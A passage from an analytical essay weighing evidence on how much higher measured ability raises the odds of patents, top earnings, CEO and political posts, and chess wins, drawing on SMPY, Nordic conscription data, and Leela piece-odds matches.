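| Tenure at any college or university | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |

The replication mostly succeeded, with somewhat lower figures. Both groups had far higher rates of doctorates and patents than the general population, in which under 2 percent of people have a doctorate and about 1 percent hold a patent.

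The curve relating ability to the chance of holding a patent must get steeper somewhere as ability rises. If the chance rose in a straight line from 1 percent for an average person to 15 percent for these children, who were about 4 SD above average, it would be below zero for anyone 1 SD below average. Most people are on the flat part of the curve, where a little more ability makes almost no difference to their chance of holding a patent.

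The results look less dramatic next to those for ordinary gifted children. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed 1,650 people from the first two cohorts, all in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning, for about four decades. Of these, 4.1 percent had earned tenure at a major research university, almost the same as the 4.3 percent in the Duke group, whose ability was far rarer. The comparison is rough because the Duke group was about ten years younger and the two studies may define a research university differently. Still, if the Duke group's extra 1.3 SD of ability had a huge effect on getting these jobs, it would probably be visible here.

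*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) estimated the SMPY group's average IQ at 186, which is too high. On a bell curve with the paper's SD of 16, only about 1 person in 26 million scores that high, so 320 such children could not have been found in the United States in four years. The estimate assumed that each extra SAT point was worth the same amount of IQ at every score level. Based on rank instead, a child at the 1-in-10,000 cut-off has an IQ of about 156 on a scale with an SD of 15.

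### Is there a point where more ability stops helping?

Many writers have proposed an ability threshold, often at an IQ of about 120, above which extra intelligence makes no difference to creative or professional success. In a 2005 letter in *Science*, 79 academics and administrators said there was little evidence that the very top scorers on standardized tests have more successful scientific careers. Lubinski and Benbow think the threshold idea comes from badly designed studies, and they have a good case.

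One flaw is that the test's ceiling hides differences in ability. By high school, both the top and the bottom quarter of SMPY's participants were scoring near the SAT's maximum. A researcher who first tested them at 17 would have seen very different careers among people with nearly the same scores, and might have concluded that ability no longer mattered.

The other flaw is range restriction, which means that a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample has similar ability. Suppose that ability and career success correlate at 0.50 in the whole population. Within the top 1 percent, the spread in ability is only about a third as large, and the correlation falls to about 0.18. An extra IQ point still adds as much to success, but luck, health and personality vary as widely as before and now account for nearly all the differences in success. In a sample of 100 people, a researcher could easily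 mistake a correlation of 0.18 for zero.

Lubinski and Benbow say that to avoid both flaws, a study needs a hard enough test, a large sample, measures of rare outcomes such as patents, and decades of follow-up. SMPY has all four, and its website now lists papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". Wai and Brown also find little consistent evidence for a threshold in creativity research. Studies that do report one place it at different levels, and *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* counts almost as many thresholds as studies.

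There is fairly strong evidence that doctorates, patents and publications have no ability threshold above which more ability stops helping. But each increase in ability can still add only a little. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and scientific achievement. At that correlation, someone 2 SD above average in ability achieves more in science than someone of average ability about 61 percent of the time. Both figures may be somewhat too low, because the studies relied mainly on one self-report questionnaire and some may also suffer from range restriction.

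### Schooling, family and ambition

In the 1-in-10,000 group, 95 percent had used some form of accelerated schooling and 49 percent had skipped a grade. Lubinski and Benbow report that gifted children who had more acceleration later produced more scientific publications and other creative work than equally able children who had less. Part of the success in these studies may therefore be due to extra teaching, which the children got because of their scores.

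Nobody has compared SMPY's participants with lower-scoring children who had similar families and similar ambition. The closest comparison group is the cohort of graduate students, whom the researchers chose because they had already done well. The 1-in-10,000 group matched them in posts at the top 50 universities and included many more people with incomes of at least $250,000, but the graduate students held more patents.

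Family background seems to matter. About 30 percent of the 1-in-10,000 group had at least one parent born abroad, compared with 41 percent of its most successful members. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (2015) suggested that pushy parents or good schools might explain some of the high scores. Gelman, who joined SMPY at age 11, replied that pushing children to take standardized tests early was not common in the 1970s. He and his classmates took the SAT without practice.

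Lubinski and Benbow have answered some of these objections. One is that high scores help people only by getting them into good universities, and that their degrees account for their later success. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, compared 1,586 participants with others who had the same level of degree. At the bachelor's, master's and doctoral levels, those with higher scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Another objection is that families who enter talent searches are unusual, but *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that the differences within the top 1 percent also appear in random samples.

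Ambition is harder to rule out, since it could raise both a child's score at 12 and their number of patents at 40. Lubinski and Benbow accept that it matters a great deal. They followed 714 of the elite graduate students to age 50 and found that the leaders in science had put more time into their careers and had scored higher on self-confidence and dominance at the start. Terman made a similar point in 1931, quoting the test pioneer Alfred Binet's remark that the world is a battle of wills as much as of intellects.

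Opportunity can matter more than any of the differences in ability measured here. The women in Terman's study and in SMPY's first two cohorts were all roughly in the top 1 percent of ability, but 4 percent of Terman's women earned doctorates, compared with 24 percent of SMPY's. That is an odds ratio of 7.6, compared with 2.3 for scoring 700 rather than 500. The share among men hardly changed, at 27 and 28 percent. More careers had opened to women over the fifty years between the groups, while their ability had presumably changed little.

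### How much of this is power

A 2016 feature in *Nature* concluded from SMPY that the precociously gifted greatly "outweigh the rest of society in their influence", which may be true per person but is misleading about the total. People could qualify for the 1-in-10,000 group in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, so at most 2 in 10,000 Americans are this gifted. If 15 percent of them hold patents and 1 percent of all adults do, they account for at most 3 of every 1,000 patent holders. Their patents would have to be extraordinarily important to outweigh everyone else's.

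Most of the outcomes in these studies are also credentials, publications or inventions, which give little control over other people. A tenured professor, for example, has a secure job and perhaps a laboratory. The 1,650 people in the four-decade follow-up had won an average of about $217,000 in research grants over their careers, or $358 million in total.

The best evidence about power is that 2.3 percent of the group, or about 38 people, were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. That is surely far more than in a random group of Americans, though these executives had very different amounts of control. The paper also reported that 15 percent of Gelman's cohort were chief executives, which surprised him, and he suspected that the figure included self-employed people with their own businesses. Pay across the group was good but mostly not spectacular, with a median of $150,000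 for married men in Gelman's cohort.

The 2021 review also lists the most striking careers among the 579 people in the SMPY and Duke groups. One person became a deputy assistant to an American president, another argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court, and a third earned over $100,000 a year playing poker. Those on the list who held government posts were deputies, advisers and lawyers, who can have a lot of influence but usually need someone else's approval to act.

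More recent work has so far added little about power. The study's main 2025 paper covers participants' views of their education. Lubinski's February 2026 publication list includes a paper in preparation on how exceptionally able people benefit their communities. In *Study Updates*, Benbow and Lubinski (2026) say they plan to begin the next survey of the 1970s cohorts in January 2027, about 15 years after the last one.

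Even a complete survey could miss a large effect on access to the highest offices, because so few people hold them. About one American adult in 500,000 is a member of Congress. If the most gifted were 100 times as likely as other people to get there, the expected number of members among all 579 would be only about 0.1. Detecting such an effect requires records of whole populations.

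## Test scores, top earnings and positions of authority

For decades, the Nordic armies gave almost every young man an intelligence test, and government registers later recorded his earnings and occupation. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, the tests date from the 1940s and 1950s and were inspired by American group tests of the World Wars. Most men took them at about 18 to 20, before a career could affect their scores. The records include enough chief executives, mayors and members of parliament for researchers to study these groups.

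Most of this research uses a nine-point scale called the stanine. Each step is half an SD, or 7.5 IQ points. The middle fifth of men get a 5 and the top 4 percent get a 9. Swedish conscripts had good reason to try hard, since better results led to more rewarding postings.

In Sweden, a psychologist also interviewed each conscript and rated him on traits such as willingness to take responsibility, persistence and emotional stability. Researchers call this rating noncognitive ability. Lindqvist and Vestman (2009), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, found that it predicted success at work substantially better than the intelligence score. Men with very low earnings or long spells of unemployment tended to lack noncognitive ability rather than intelligence.

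### The dispute over top earners

Keuschnigg and colleagues used the Swedish records to compare men's ability across wage levels. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, roughly the 90th percentile, and then stayed flat at about 1 SD above average. The top 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them but, according to Linköping University (2023), earned about twice as much. Job prestige showed a similar but weaker plateau.

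Even 1 SD may slightly overstate the top earners' lead in test scores. The average score in the sample was 5.45, so if the researchers measured from the scale's midpoint of 5, the top earners were only about 0.8 SD above the average man in the study.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, studied over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found nearly the opposite. The top 1 percent of earners scored 1 SD higher on average than median earners, who scored only about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1 percent. The curve was steepest at the very top, whether they plotted average ability at each level of earnings or average earnings at each level of ability.

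*IQ matters more at the very top*, a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Tyler Cowen, connects this result with his claim that the top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. But if median earners are about average in ability, the top 1 percent of earners have an average IQ of about 115, and roughly one man in six scores higher than that.

### What a correlation of 0.4 looks like at the top

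A linear relation would produce much of the steepening in Finland and Norway. Suppose that ability and earnings correlate at 0.4 and that both follow bell curves, with earnings rescaled to fit one. Men's average ability then rises by 0.4 SD for each SD of earnings. The top 1 percent of earners are on average 2.67 SD above the mean in earnings, so their average ability would be 0.4 × 2.67, or about 1.07 SD, above that of the median earner. This is very close to the real figure.

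The line bends when earnings are plotted as percentiles, because a percentile is a much bigger step at the top than in the middle. Moving up one percentile from the median means earning only 0.025 SD more, which goes with a 0.01 SD rise in average ability. Moving from the second-highest percentile to the highest means earning 0.49 SD more, which goes with a rise of about 0.2 SD, or 3 IQ points. The slope in ranks is therefore about 20 times as steep at the top, although each extra SD of earnings goes with the same rise in average ability there as in the middle.

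The curve still bends when ability is also measured in percentiles. In Terviö's Finnish data, men at the 80th, 90th and 100th percentiles of earnings are on average at about the 60th, 68th and 80th percentiles of ability. The straight-line model with a correlation of 0.4 gives the 60th, 65th and 78th.

The model fits less well in other respects. It predicts that the bottom 1 percent of earners score 1.07 SD below the median earner, twice the real gap. Terviö guesses that many men with near-zero earnings were ill, or were living abroad without having told the authorities, and could otherwise have earned much more. The middle half of scores spans 0.9 SD in the top percentile of earners and about 1.5 SD in the lower half of the earnings distribution, whereas the model predicts 1.24 SD at every level of earnings. Men with very low scores almost never become top earners, but some men with high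 scores earn very little.

The table uses the same model, with a correlation of 0.4, to estimate earnings from ability rather than ability from earnings.

| Ability | IQ | Average earnings percentile | Chance of being in the top 1% of earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 50 | 0.6% |
| +1 SD | 115 | 62 | 1.8% |
| +2 SD | 130 | 72 | 4.8% |
| +3 SD | 145 | 81 | 11% |

As ability increases, average rank rises by less at each step (12, 10 and then 9 points), while the chance of reaching the top 1 percent rises by more. A man with an IQ of 130 is more than eight times as likely to reach the top 1 percent as a man with an IQ of 100, but about 95 percent of men with an IQ of 130 do not.

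In the same model, almost half of the top earners have an IQ below 115, and about one in eight is below average. Men in the middle of the ability range fill many of the top places because there are so many more of them, even though each has a small chance. The ordinary scores of top earners therefore don't show that high ability is no help. Very able men have better odds, though this doesn't mean that most of them succeed.

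High scorers were also more likely to be inventors. Terviö cites research by Aghion and colleagues that matched the Finnish scores to patent filings. About 7 percent of the men with the highest score on the visuospatial part of the test were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of the men below the median.

### Why Sweden might be different

In the straight-line model, average ability rises by about 0.55 SD, or 8 IQ points, between the 90th percentile of earnings and the top 1 percent, but in the Swedish study it did not rise. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, because the top 1 percent of the sample includes about 590 men, enough to measure their average to within about 1 IQ point.

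Wide score bands could hide an increase in ability among top earners, but they could not make the share of men in the highest band fall, as it does steeply in Sweden above the 97th earnings percentile. *Cognitive Ability in Late Adolescence and Disability Pension in Middle Age* gives the top Swedish band as everyone with an IQ above about 126, so the data cannot distinguish 130 from 150. But the Norwegian army also reports its scores in nine bands, as *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* describes, and the Finnish curve still gets steeper near the top when Terviö redraws it in stanines. In Finland, the share of men with the highest score keeps rising with earnings and reaches 29 percent in the top percentile.

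Age might also matter, if high ability takes a long time to pay off. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income*, a blog post, seems to be the only attempt to reconcile the studies. It uses Swedish charts of men 2, 10 and 20 years into their careers. After 10 years, average ability is roughly flat across the top four percentiles of earnings. After 20 years, it still rises up to the top percentile, though more slowly above the 90th. The post suggests that the Swedish study measured many men too early in their careers. However, the main Swedish result uses wages averaged over 11 years centred on age 40, and Terviö chose ages 35 to 45 in Finland to match it.

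The men in the Swedish study may have been unusual for their age. The researchers started with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003 and ended up with 59,387, according to a passage from the paper quoted on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023). They accepted men who had taken the army test as early as 1971 to 1977, who were already over 30 in 1991. A man who left school in 1984 and worked from then on would apparently not be in the study. Finland's main panel, which includes 336,000 men, has no such rule about when they started work.

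Late starters have less experience at 40 than other men their age, so their wages may resemble the early-career wages in the blog post's charts. Many had probably also spent a long time at university, which would raise average ability among well-paid men just below the top. This is probably the most promising explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Emigration probably doesn't explain this result. If the most able Swedes left for London or New York, the top earners who stayed would look less able, but Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* that too few people leave Sweden to change the distribution of talent noticeably.

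Another possibility, suggested by Böhm and colleagues' main finding, is that some top pay in Sweden has little to do with ability. Average earnings in Swedish finance rose from 110 percent of the private-sector average in the mid-1980s to 170 percent in 2014, but finance workers' test scores did not improve after 1990, when the test data begin. Relative pay rose even for secretaries and doorkeepers in finance, and people in law, consulting and information technology had more of the measured talent than finance workers but earned less. The researchers conclude that finance firms were probably sharing unusually high profits with their staff. Finance pay rose similarly in the United States, though, so it isn't clear why Finland and Norway would have escaped the effect.

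Terviö considers whether the difference between the two countries comes from how earnings were recorded or who was tested. High earners may take some of their pay as capital income, which wage data miss, and the two countries may classify it differently. Leaving out income from running a business made little difference in Finland. The Swedish army tested 94 percent of men because it tested them before they began their service, while the Finnish army tested only those who served, about 80 percent. But over 85 percent of the top tenth of Finnish earners did serve, so the missing men would have to be very unusual to change the curve. In 2023 he called the difference a mystery, and no later study seems to have explained it.

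Keuschnigg and his co-authors had predicted a plateau, reasoning that family background and luck matter most at the top. The argument about luck rests on a model that Denrell and Liu published in 2012, which Oikofuge explains in another blog post, *Keuschnigg et al.* Simulated people go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely, so a few lucky early successes can carry a moderately skilled person to an extreme result. Highly skilled people also do well, but there are few of them, and luck cannot add much to a record that is already excellent. The most successful people therefore have less skill on average than people who did slightly less well. This could well happen in real careers, but the model doesn't explain why it would happen in Sweden and not in a neighbouring country.

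If the Swedish plateau is real, it would show that men who earn €120,000 are no more able, on average, than men who earn €60,000. It would not show that extra ability stops being useful at an IQ of 115, because a man with an IQ of 130 could still be much more likely than a man with an IQ of 115 to earn either amount.

### Chief executives

Records of who holds which job are better evidence about power than earnings are, because high earners don't necessarily control anything. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked the army test scores of 1.3 million Swedish men to company records for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men were CEOs at some point in those years. Most ran small companies. The study defines large companies as those with more than about $1.3 billion in assets.

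The median CEO of a large company had a higher intelligence score than 83 percent of men and a higher noncognitive score than 92 percent, and he was taller than 74 percent. Adams and colleagues combined these traits, weighting each by how well it predicts that a man will become a CEO. The noncognitive score got a weight of 58 percent, intelligence 31 percent and height 12 percent. With these weights, a centimetre of height counts about as much as 0.9 IQ points. The median large-company CEO was in the top 5 percent of men on the combined measure and in the top 0.1 percent in pay.

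These figures imply that men in the top 17 percent for intelligence were about five times as likely to run a large company as the men below them. Men in the top 5 percent on the combined measure were 19 times as likely as the men below them. Both advantages are big, but the study's figures also imply that there were only about 150 of these CEOs, while more than 60,000 men were in the top 5 percent on the combined measure. A man in that group had about a 1 in 800 chance of running a large company during those seven years.

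Many able people don't want to run a company, and some become doctors or professors instead. Adams and colleagues therefore counted only the men who had gone into management and whose combined traits were at least as good as those of the median large-company CEO. There were about 18,000 of them, more than 100 times the number of large-company CEOs, and 3,610 were already running smaller companies. It seems unlikely that nearly all of these men didn't want a bigger job, and even if they had all wanted one, there were too few such jobs for most of them to get one.

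Among the CEOs, average scores rise with both pay and company size, in nearly a straight line when pay and size are on logarithmic scales. Gabaix and Landier's model, in which the most talented CEOs run the largest firms, predicts this pattern. However, the three traits account for only 7 percent of the variation in company size and 9 percent in pay. Large-company CEOs earned about 12 times as much as men outside the top professions, and nearly 10 times as much after adjusting for the traits.

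The steady rise also makes it harder to believe in a general plateau among Swedish top earners. The median small-company CEO was at the 87th percentile of pay, and small-company CEOs scored on average about 0.5 SD above other men in intelligence. The median large-company CEO was at the 99.9th percentile of pay, and large-company CEOs scored on average about two-thirds of an SD higher than small-company CEOs. These Swedish men took the same army test as the men in Keuschnigg's study, and their scores keep rising through the range of pay where Keuschnigg found no rise. Both results can be right only if other top earners, perhaps in finance or sales, become less able as their pay rises.

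Ownership lets some people become CEO without going through the usual selection. Founders and heirs who ran family companies scored about half an SD lower in intelligence than the CEOs of companies without a controlling family. Some of this gap exists because family companies tend to be smaller, but a founder also doesn't need a board's approval to get the job, and an heir may face little competition for it.

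### Politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar comparison for everyone who stood for Swedish municipal councils or the national parliament, but with intelligence scores only for the men. The table compares the politicians with people in other occupations.

| Group | Average intelligence score | CEOs with similar scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elected municipal councillors | Above average | Companies with 10–25 employees |
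| Mayors | 0.68 SD above average | Companies with 25–250 employees |
| Members of parliament | 0.84 SD above average | Between those and larger companies |
| Lawyers | Higher than mayors and CEOs | None |
| Medical doctors | Highest of all the groups | None |

Scores rise with political rank, but power doesn't match scores very closely across occupations. Doctors have the highest scores but much less say over how a town is run than its mayor. Mayors are also commonly seen as more influential than ordinary members of parliament, although their average score is slightly lower. Swedish municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and employ a fifth of its workforce. Pay doesn't match power closely either, since mayors earn substantially less than CEOs with the same scores.

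If the scores of members of parliament follow a bell curve with the same spread as those of other men, a difference of 0.84 SD in the averages means that each extra SD of intelligence multiplies a man's chance of being a member by about 2.3. A man 2 SD above average is then more than five times as likely to be a member as a man of average intelligence. But there are only 349 seats for a country with several million adults, so his chance of holding one at any given time is around 1 in 5,000, compared with less than 1 in 25,000 for an average man.

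Family privilege, which could provide both high test scores and political connections, is a poor explanation for why high scorers win office. Dal Bó and colleagues compared Swedish politicians with their own brothers and found that elected politicians outscored their brothers on intelligence tests by 70 percent as much as they outscored the whole population. Their fathers' incomes were also almost perfectly representative of Swedish fathers, whereas the fathers of doctors and of CEOs at large companies were much richer than average. The comparison with brothers doesn't prove that intelligence itself won the seats, because siblings can also differ in ambition.

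In Sweden, these scores mostly affect politicians' careers through their parties. Parties rank their candidates on a list, and voters have rarely managed to move anyone up it. Average scores rise from losing candidates to councillors to mayors, which Dal Bó and colleagues take as a sign that parties promote their more able members. An able politician therefore needs colleagues willing to back them, and Swedish parties may be better at promoting able people than parties elsewhere. Sweden has been a stable democracy for a century, and the researchers warn against applying their results to other countries.

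### What able leaders do with their positions

More able people are more likely to get positions of power, but that doesn't show that they achieve more once they have them. Adams and colleagues looked at CEOs who had moved from one company to another. Companies' borrowing, acquisitions and performance changed with the CEO, but the three traits explained only about 2 or 3 percent of the differences between CEOs in these respects. More intelligent CEOs tended to borrow more and buy more companies. Their companies had slightly worse operating results, perhaps because companies in trouble look harder for an able CEO.

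This is a fairly weak test of whether intelligence makes leaders more effective. A company's results depend on many things besides its CEO, and a board that hires a less intelligent CEO has probably seen some other strength in that person. So intelligence could help every CEO and still be almost unrelated to results among those hired. Similarly, height matters a lot in basketball but may predict little among professional players, because the shorter ones had to be unusually good at something else.

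More intelligence can eventually hurt a leader's ratings from colleagues, however. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that a leader's influence over a group is greatest when the leader is about 1.2 SD more intelligent than the group's average member. A cleverer leader may find better solutions, but the others have more trouble following the reasoning. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested this on 379 mid-level managers at private companies, using an intelligence test and ratings from people who worked with them. Leadership ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

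The ratings measure how managers came across to the people around them, and some of the managers with lower ratings may have made better decisions. Few managers had IQ scores far above 120, so the decline is less certain than the rise. The result matters most for power that depends on persuading colleagues, and less for the power of a founder who owns the company. In Simonton's theory, the best level of intelligence depends on the group, and would be about 133 for a team with an average IQ of 115.

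## Chess and what a rating advantage wins

Chess players earn ratings from their results against one another, so we can say far more exactly than in business or politics how often a slightly stronger competitor wins. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the expected score, with a win counting as 1 point and a draw as half. Every 400 points of difference multiply the odds by ten, so a player who leads by d points scores 10^(d/400) points for each point the opponent scores. Dividing by the total gives

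expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating lead | Expected score | Ratio of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 |

The Elo formula is a contest success function with a decisiveness of 1 if we define a player's strength as 10^(rating/400). A player rated 2000 then has a strength of 100,000 and a player rated 1600 has a strength of 10,000, so the stronger player's expected score is 100,000/110,000, or 91 percent. The first 100 points of rating advantage add 14 percentage points to the expected score, and the fourth 100 add only 6.

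Luck affects chess results because players have good and bad days. In Arpad Elo's original model, which *Chess players' fame versus their merit* (2015) describes, each player's performance varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 200 points, and whoever performs better in a game wins it. The model gives almost the same table. Playing more games reduces the effect of luck. If no games end in draws, a player with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent of single games but 83 percent of 11-game matches.

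The formula infers strength from results, so it can't show how much extra thinking it takes to win more often. Thinking time gives a rough idea. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by the people who run handicap games with the chess program Leela Chess Zero, gives the usual estimate that people play about 500 rating points better in long tournament games than in blitz. Under the time limits it compares, each player has about 120 minutes for a 60-move tournament game and 5 minutes for a blitz game of the same length. If the same gap applied when only one side had the extra time, 24 times as much thinking would multiply the odds by about 18. That makes the decisiveness of thinking time about 0.9, so a player with 10 percent more time than the opponent would score only about 52 percent.

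### How far apart the players are

About 502,000 people had standard ratings from the International Chess Federation (FIDE) in 2025, according to ChessBase's *Chess Statistics Today*. *A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings* (2011) found that a bell curve fits the ratings well. In 2015, about 5.3 percent of rated players had at least 2300 and 0.68 percent had at least 2500, the level for a grandmaster, according to figures in *Giraffe* (2015). On a bell curve, these shares imply a standard deviation of about 235 points. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) shows that ratings have bunched up around 1400 to 1500 since FIDE changed its rules in March 2024, so more recent figures would be less useful for this estimate.

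A player who is 1 SD better than another should therefore score about 79 percent, and one who is 2 SD better about 94 percent. Intelligence scores give a much smaller advantage at work, where someone 1 SD above average outperforms an average colleague 57 to 66 percent of the time. The comparison is tilted toward chess because a chess rating measures skill at the same game it predicts.

The top-ranked chess player has a small rating lead. Magnus Carlsen has been ranked first since 2011, and in December 2025 he was 30 points ahead of Hikaru Nakamura (Onmanorama, 2025). By December 2026 his rating had fallen to 2804, and Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana were each 12 points behind (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). His expected score against either of them is now 51.7 percent.

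Small differences between groups can matter much more among top players than among average ones. In *Anyone for chess?*, Hjort (2026) analysed the ratings of 14,671 active men and 753 active women. He argues that even if two groups have nearly the same average, a slightly larger spread in one may explain a gap among the very best players. For example, if two equally large groups had the same average but one had a 10 percent larger SD, that group would have 1.5 times as many members more than 2 SD above average and more than four times as many above 4 SD, measured by the other group's SD. Hjort's argument concerns who reaches the top, and the best players in the two groups could still be nearly equal in playing strength.

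### Intelligence and chess skill

A lead in chess mostly reflects things other than general intelligence. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Alexander Burgoyne, Zach Hambrick and their co-authors found an average correlation of about 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill, so ability accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in skill. *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Henion, 2016) presents this as evidence against the theory that expertise comes only from intensive training.

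If this correlation holds among rated players, someone 1 SD more intelligent than an opponent would have a rating about 56 points higher on average. Because ratings vary a lot among equally intelligent people, the more intelligent player would score about 55 percent, or 60 percent with a lead of 2 SD. These estimates may be too high for serious players. The meta-analysis found a correlation between reasoning ability and chess skill of 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones, though range restriction may explain part of the drop.

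A later study of 90 tournament players aged 10 to 77 found a larger role for intelligence. The University of Graz, whose researchers took part, says that intelligence and practice are equally important and that more intelligent people benefit more from regular practice. A small advantage in intelligence could therefore lead to a growing advantage in chess skill over years of training, unless the other player trains more.

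### Prize money

Prize money rises much faster with rating than the chance of winning does. The table combines the ratings of the top four players in December 2025 with their prize money for that year, as reported in Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen tops chess earnings in 2025 with nearly $1.5 million* (2026).

| Player | Rating | Carlsen's expected score against him | Prize money in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
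| Carlsen | 2840 | – | $1,455,276 |
| Nakamura | 2810 | 54% | $588,911 |
| Caruana | 2795 | 56% | $889,598 |
| Keymer | 2776 | 59% | $452,439 |

Carlsen won about 2.5 times as much prize money as Nakamura, partly because he played in 16 events and Nakamura played in 11. Only 26 players, or about one rated player in 19,000, won more than $100,000. A rating of 2669 ranked 46th in the world in early 2026, according to *'Best 14-Year-Old That The World Has Ever Seen' Erdogmus Climbs*. A player with that rating can expect to score 27 percent of the points against Carlsen but probably wins less than 7 percent as much prize money as he does.

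Prizes depend on much more than rating. Gukesh Dommaraju won over $1.57 million in 2024 (The Bridge, *Gukesh, Humpy among four Indians in 2024 highest chess earners list*, 2025), mostly from the world championship match. In 2025, without a title match, he won $202,292 and came 17th on the money list. Only two people can play for the title, so a large part of the money depends on qualifying for one event. The comparison between ratings and prizes is also rough because many of the prizes come from fast games and chess variants, which standard ratings don't cover.

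None of this money helps Carlsen in his next game. He starts with the same sixteen pieces as everyone else, so his wins don't compound the way conquests can.

### Playing with fewer pieces

Stronger chess players have long given weaker opponents odds, which means starting without some of their own pieces to make the game more even. These games can show how much skill it takes to make up for fewer resources. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

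*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes a series of games that the blogger titotal played in 2023 against Stockfish, a chess program with an estimated rating of about 3549. titotal's own rating was about 1100, which made the chance of winning a normal game about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without one rook, it won nearly every game, and titotal needed about 50 games to win once. Without one knight, Stockfish won every time.

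Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, but the results were very different. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts in the corner and is hard to use until late in the game, so Stockfish was effectively playing with equal forces at first. By the time its opponent could use the extra rook, much of that advantage had gone.

Equal trades favour the side with more pieces. With an extra queen, titotal started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 percent. After both sides had traded all their knights and bishops, the count was 27 to 18, a lead of 50 percent. Trading also simplified the position, which left Stockfish fewer chances to set traps.

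These results probably understate the value of skill, because Stockfish looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Against a weak player, it is often better to avoid trades and make the position complicated. Discussing odds games by Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes on his website that creating and keeping tension matters much more in such games than playing the best moves, even if it means giving up more pawns.

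Leela's handicap versions play in this way. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread, explains that the developers first used a setting that makes the program treat its opponent as weaker, then trained separate networks for particular handicaps. Leela did much better than the program Komodo Dragon, which had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 playing without a knight against grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero (2024) reported that a specially trained network won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at the same time limit.

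The table gives the main results since then. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap versions on his home computers, reported the three matches against Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The queen-for-knight result is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and in those games the human started without a knight. Where two times appear, the second is the time added after each move.

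| Leela's missing piece | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura, 2025 | 88% (14–2) |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura, 2025 | 68% (9.5–4.5) |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | World top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | 75% (39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses) |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Club players and masters, average rating 2166, 2025 | 71% (18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses) |
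| Two knights | 90 min + 30 s | Lower-rated players and juniors, 2025 | 50% (1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss) |
| Queen, for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 41% (14–20) |
| Queen | Bullet, faster than blitz | Nakamura, 2025 | 50% |

Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, was the only person to beat the queen-for-knight version over a series of games, though several other grandmasters tried. Nakamura was surprised that he did so badly with an extra rook, because he had expected it to help him much more than an extra knight.

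More thinking time helps the side with more pieces. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz games but only 2321 in long ones. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in long games, an international master rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and a grandmaster rated about 2600 with an extra knight. Even so, winning with an extra rook took nearly perfect play. In Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by a popular chess website, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

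The handicap needed to beat Leela has also grown. An early version without a queen played at about the level of a player rated 1800 in rapid games on the website Lichess, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By December 2025, a person needed to be close to international master level to break even with it in blitz. The faster games explain some of this change, but the developers also trained much better networks. An amateur like titotal would almost certainly lose to the current version in blitz.

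All these matches involve huge gaps in skill. For modest gaps, the best figures are Kaufman's estimates, which titotal quotes. A player rated 1800 can probably start without a knight and have an even game against one rated 1400, and so can a 1400 player against an 1100. A knight is about 8 percent of a side's material, so among club players, a handicap of that size cancels a lead of 1.3 to 1.7 SD in skill. In a normal game, a player with such a lead would score 85 to 91 percent of the points.

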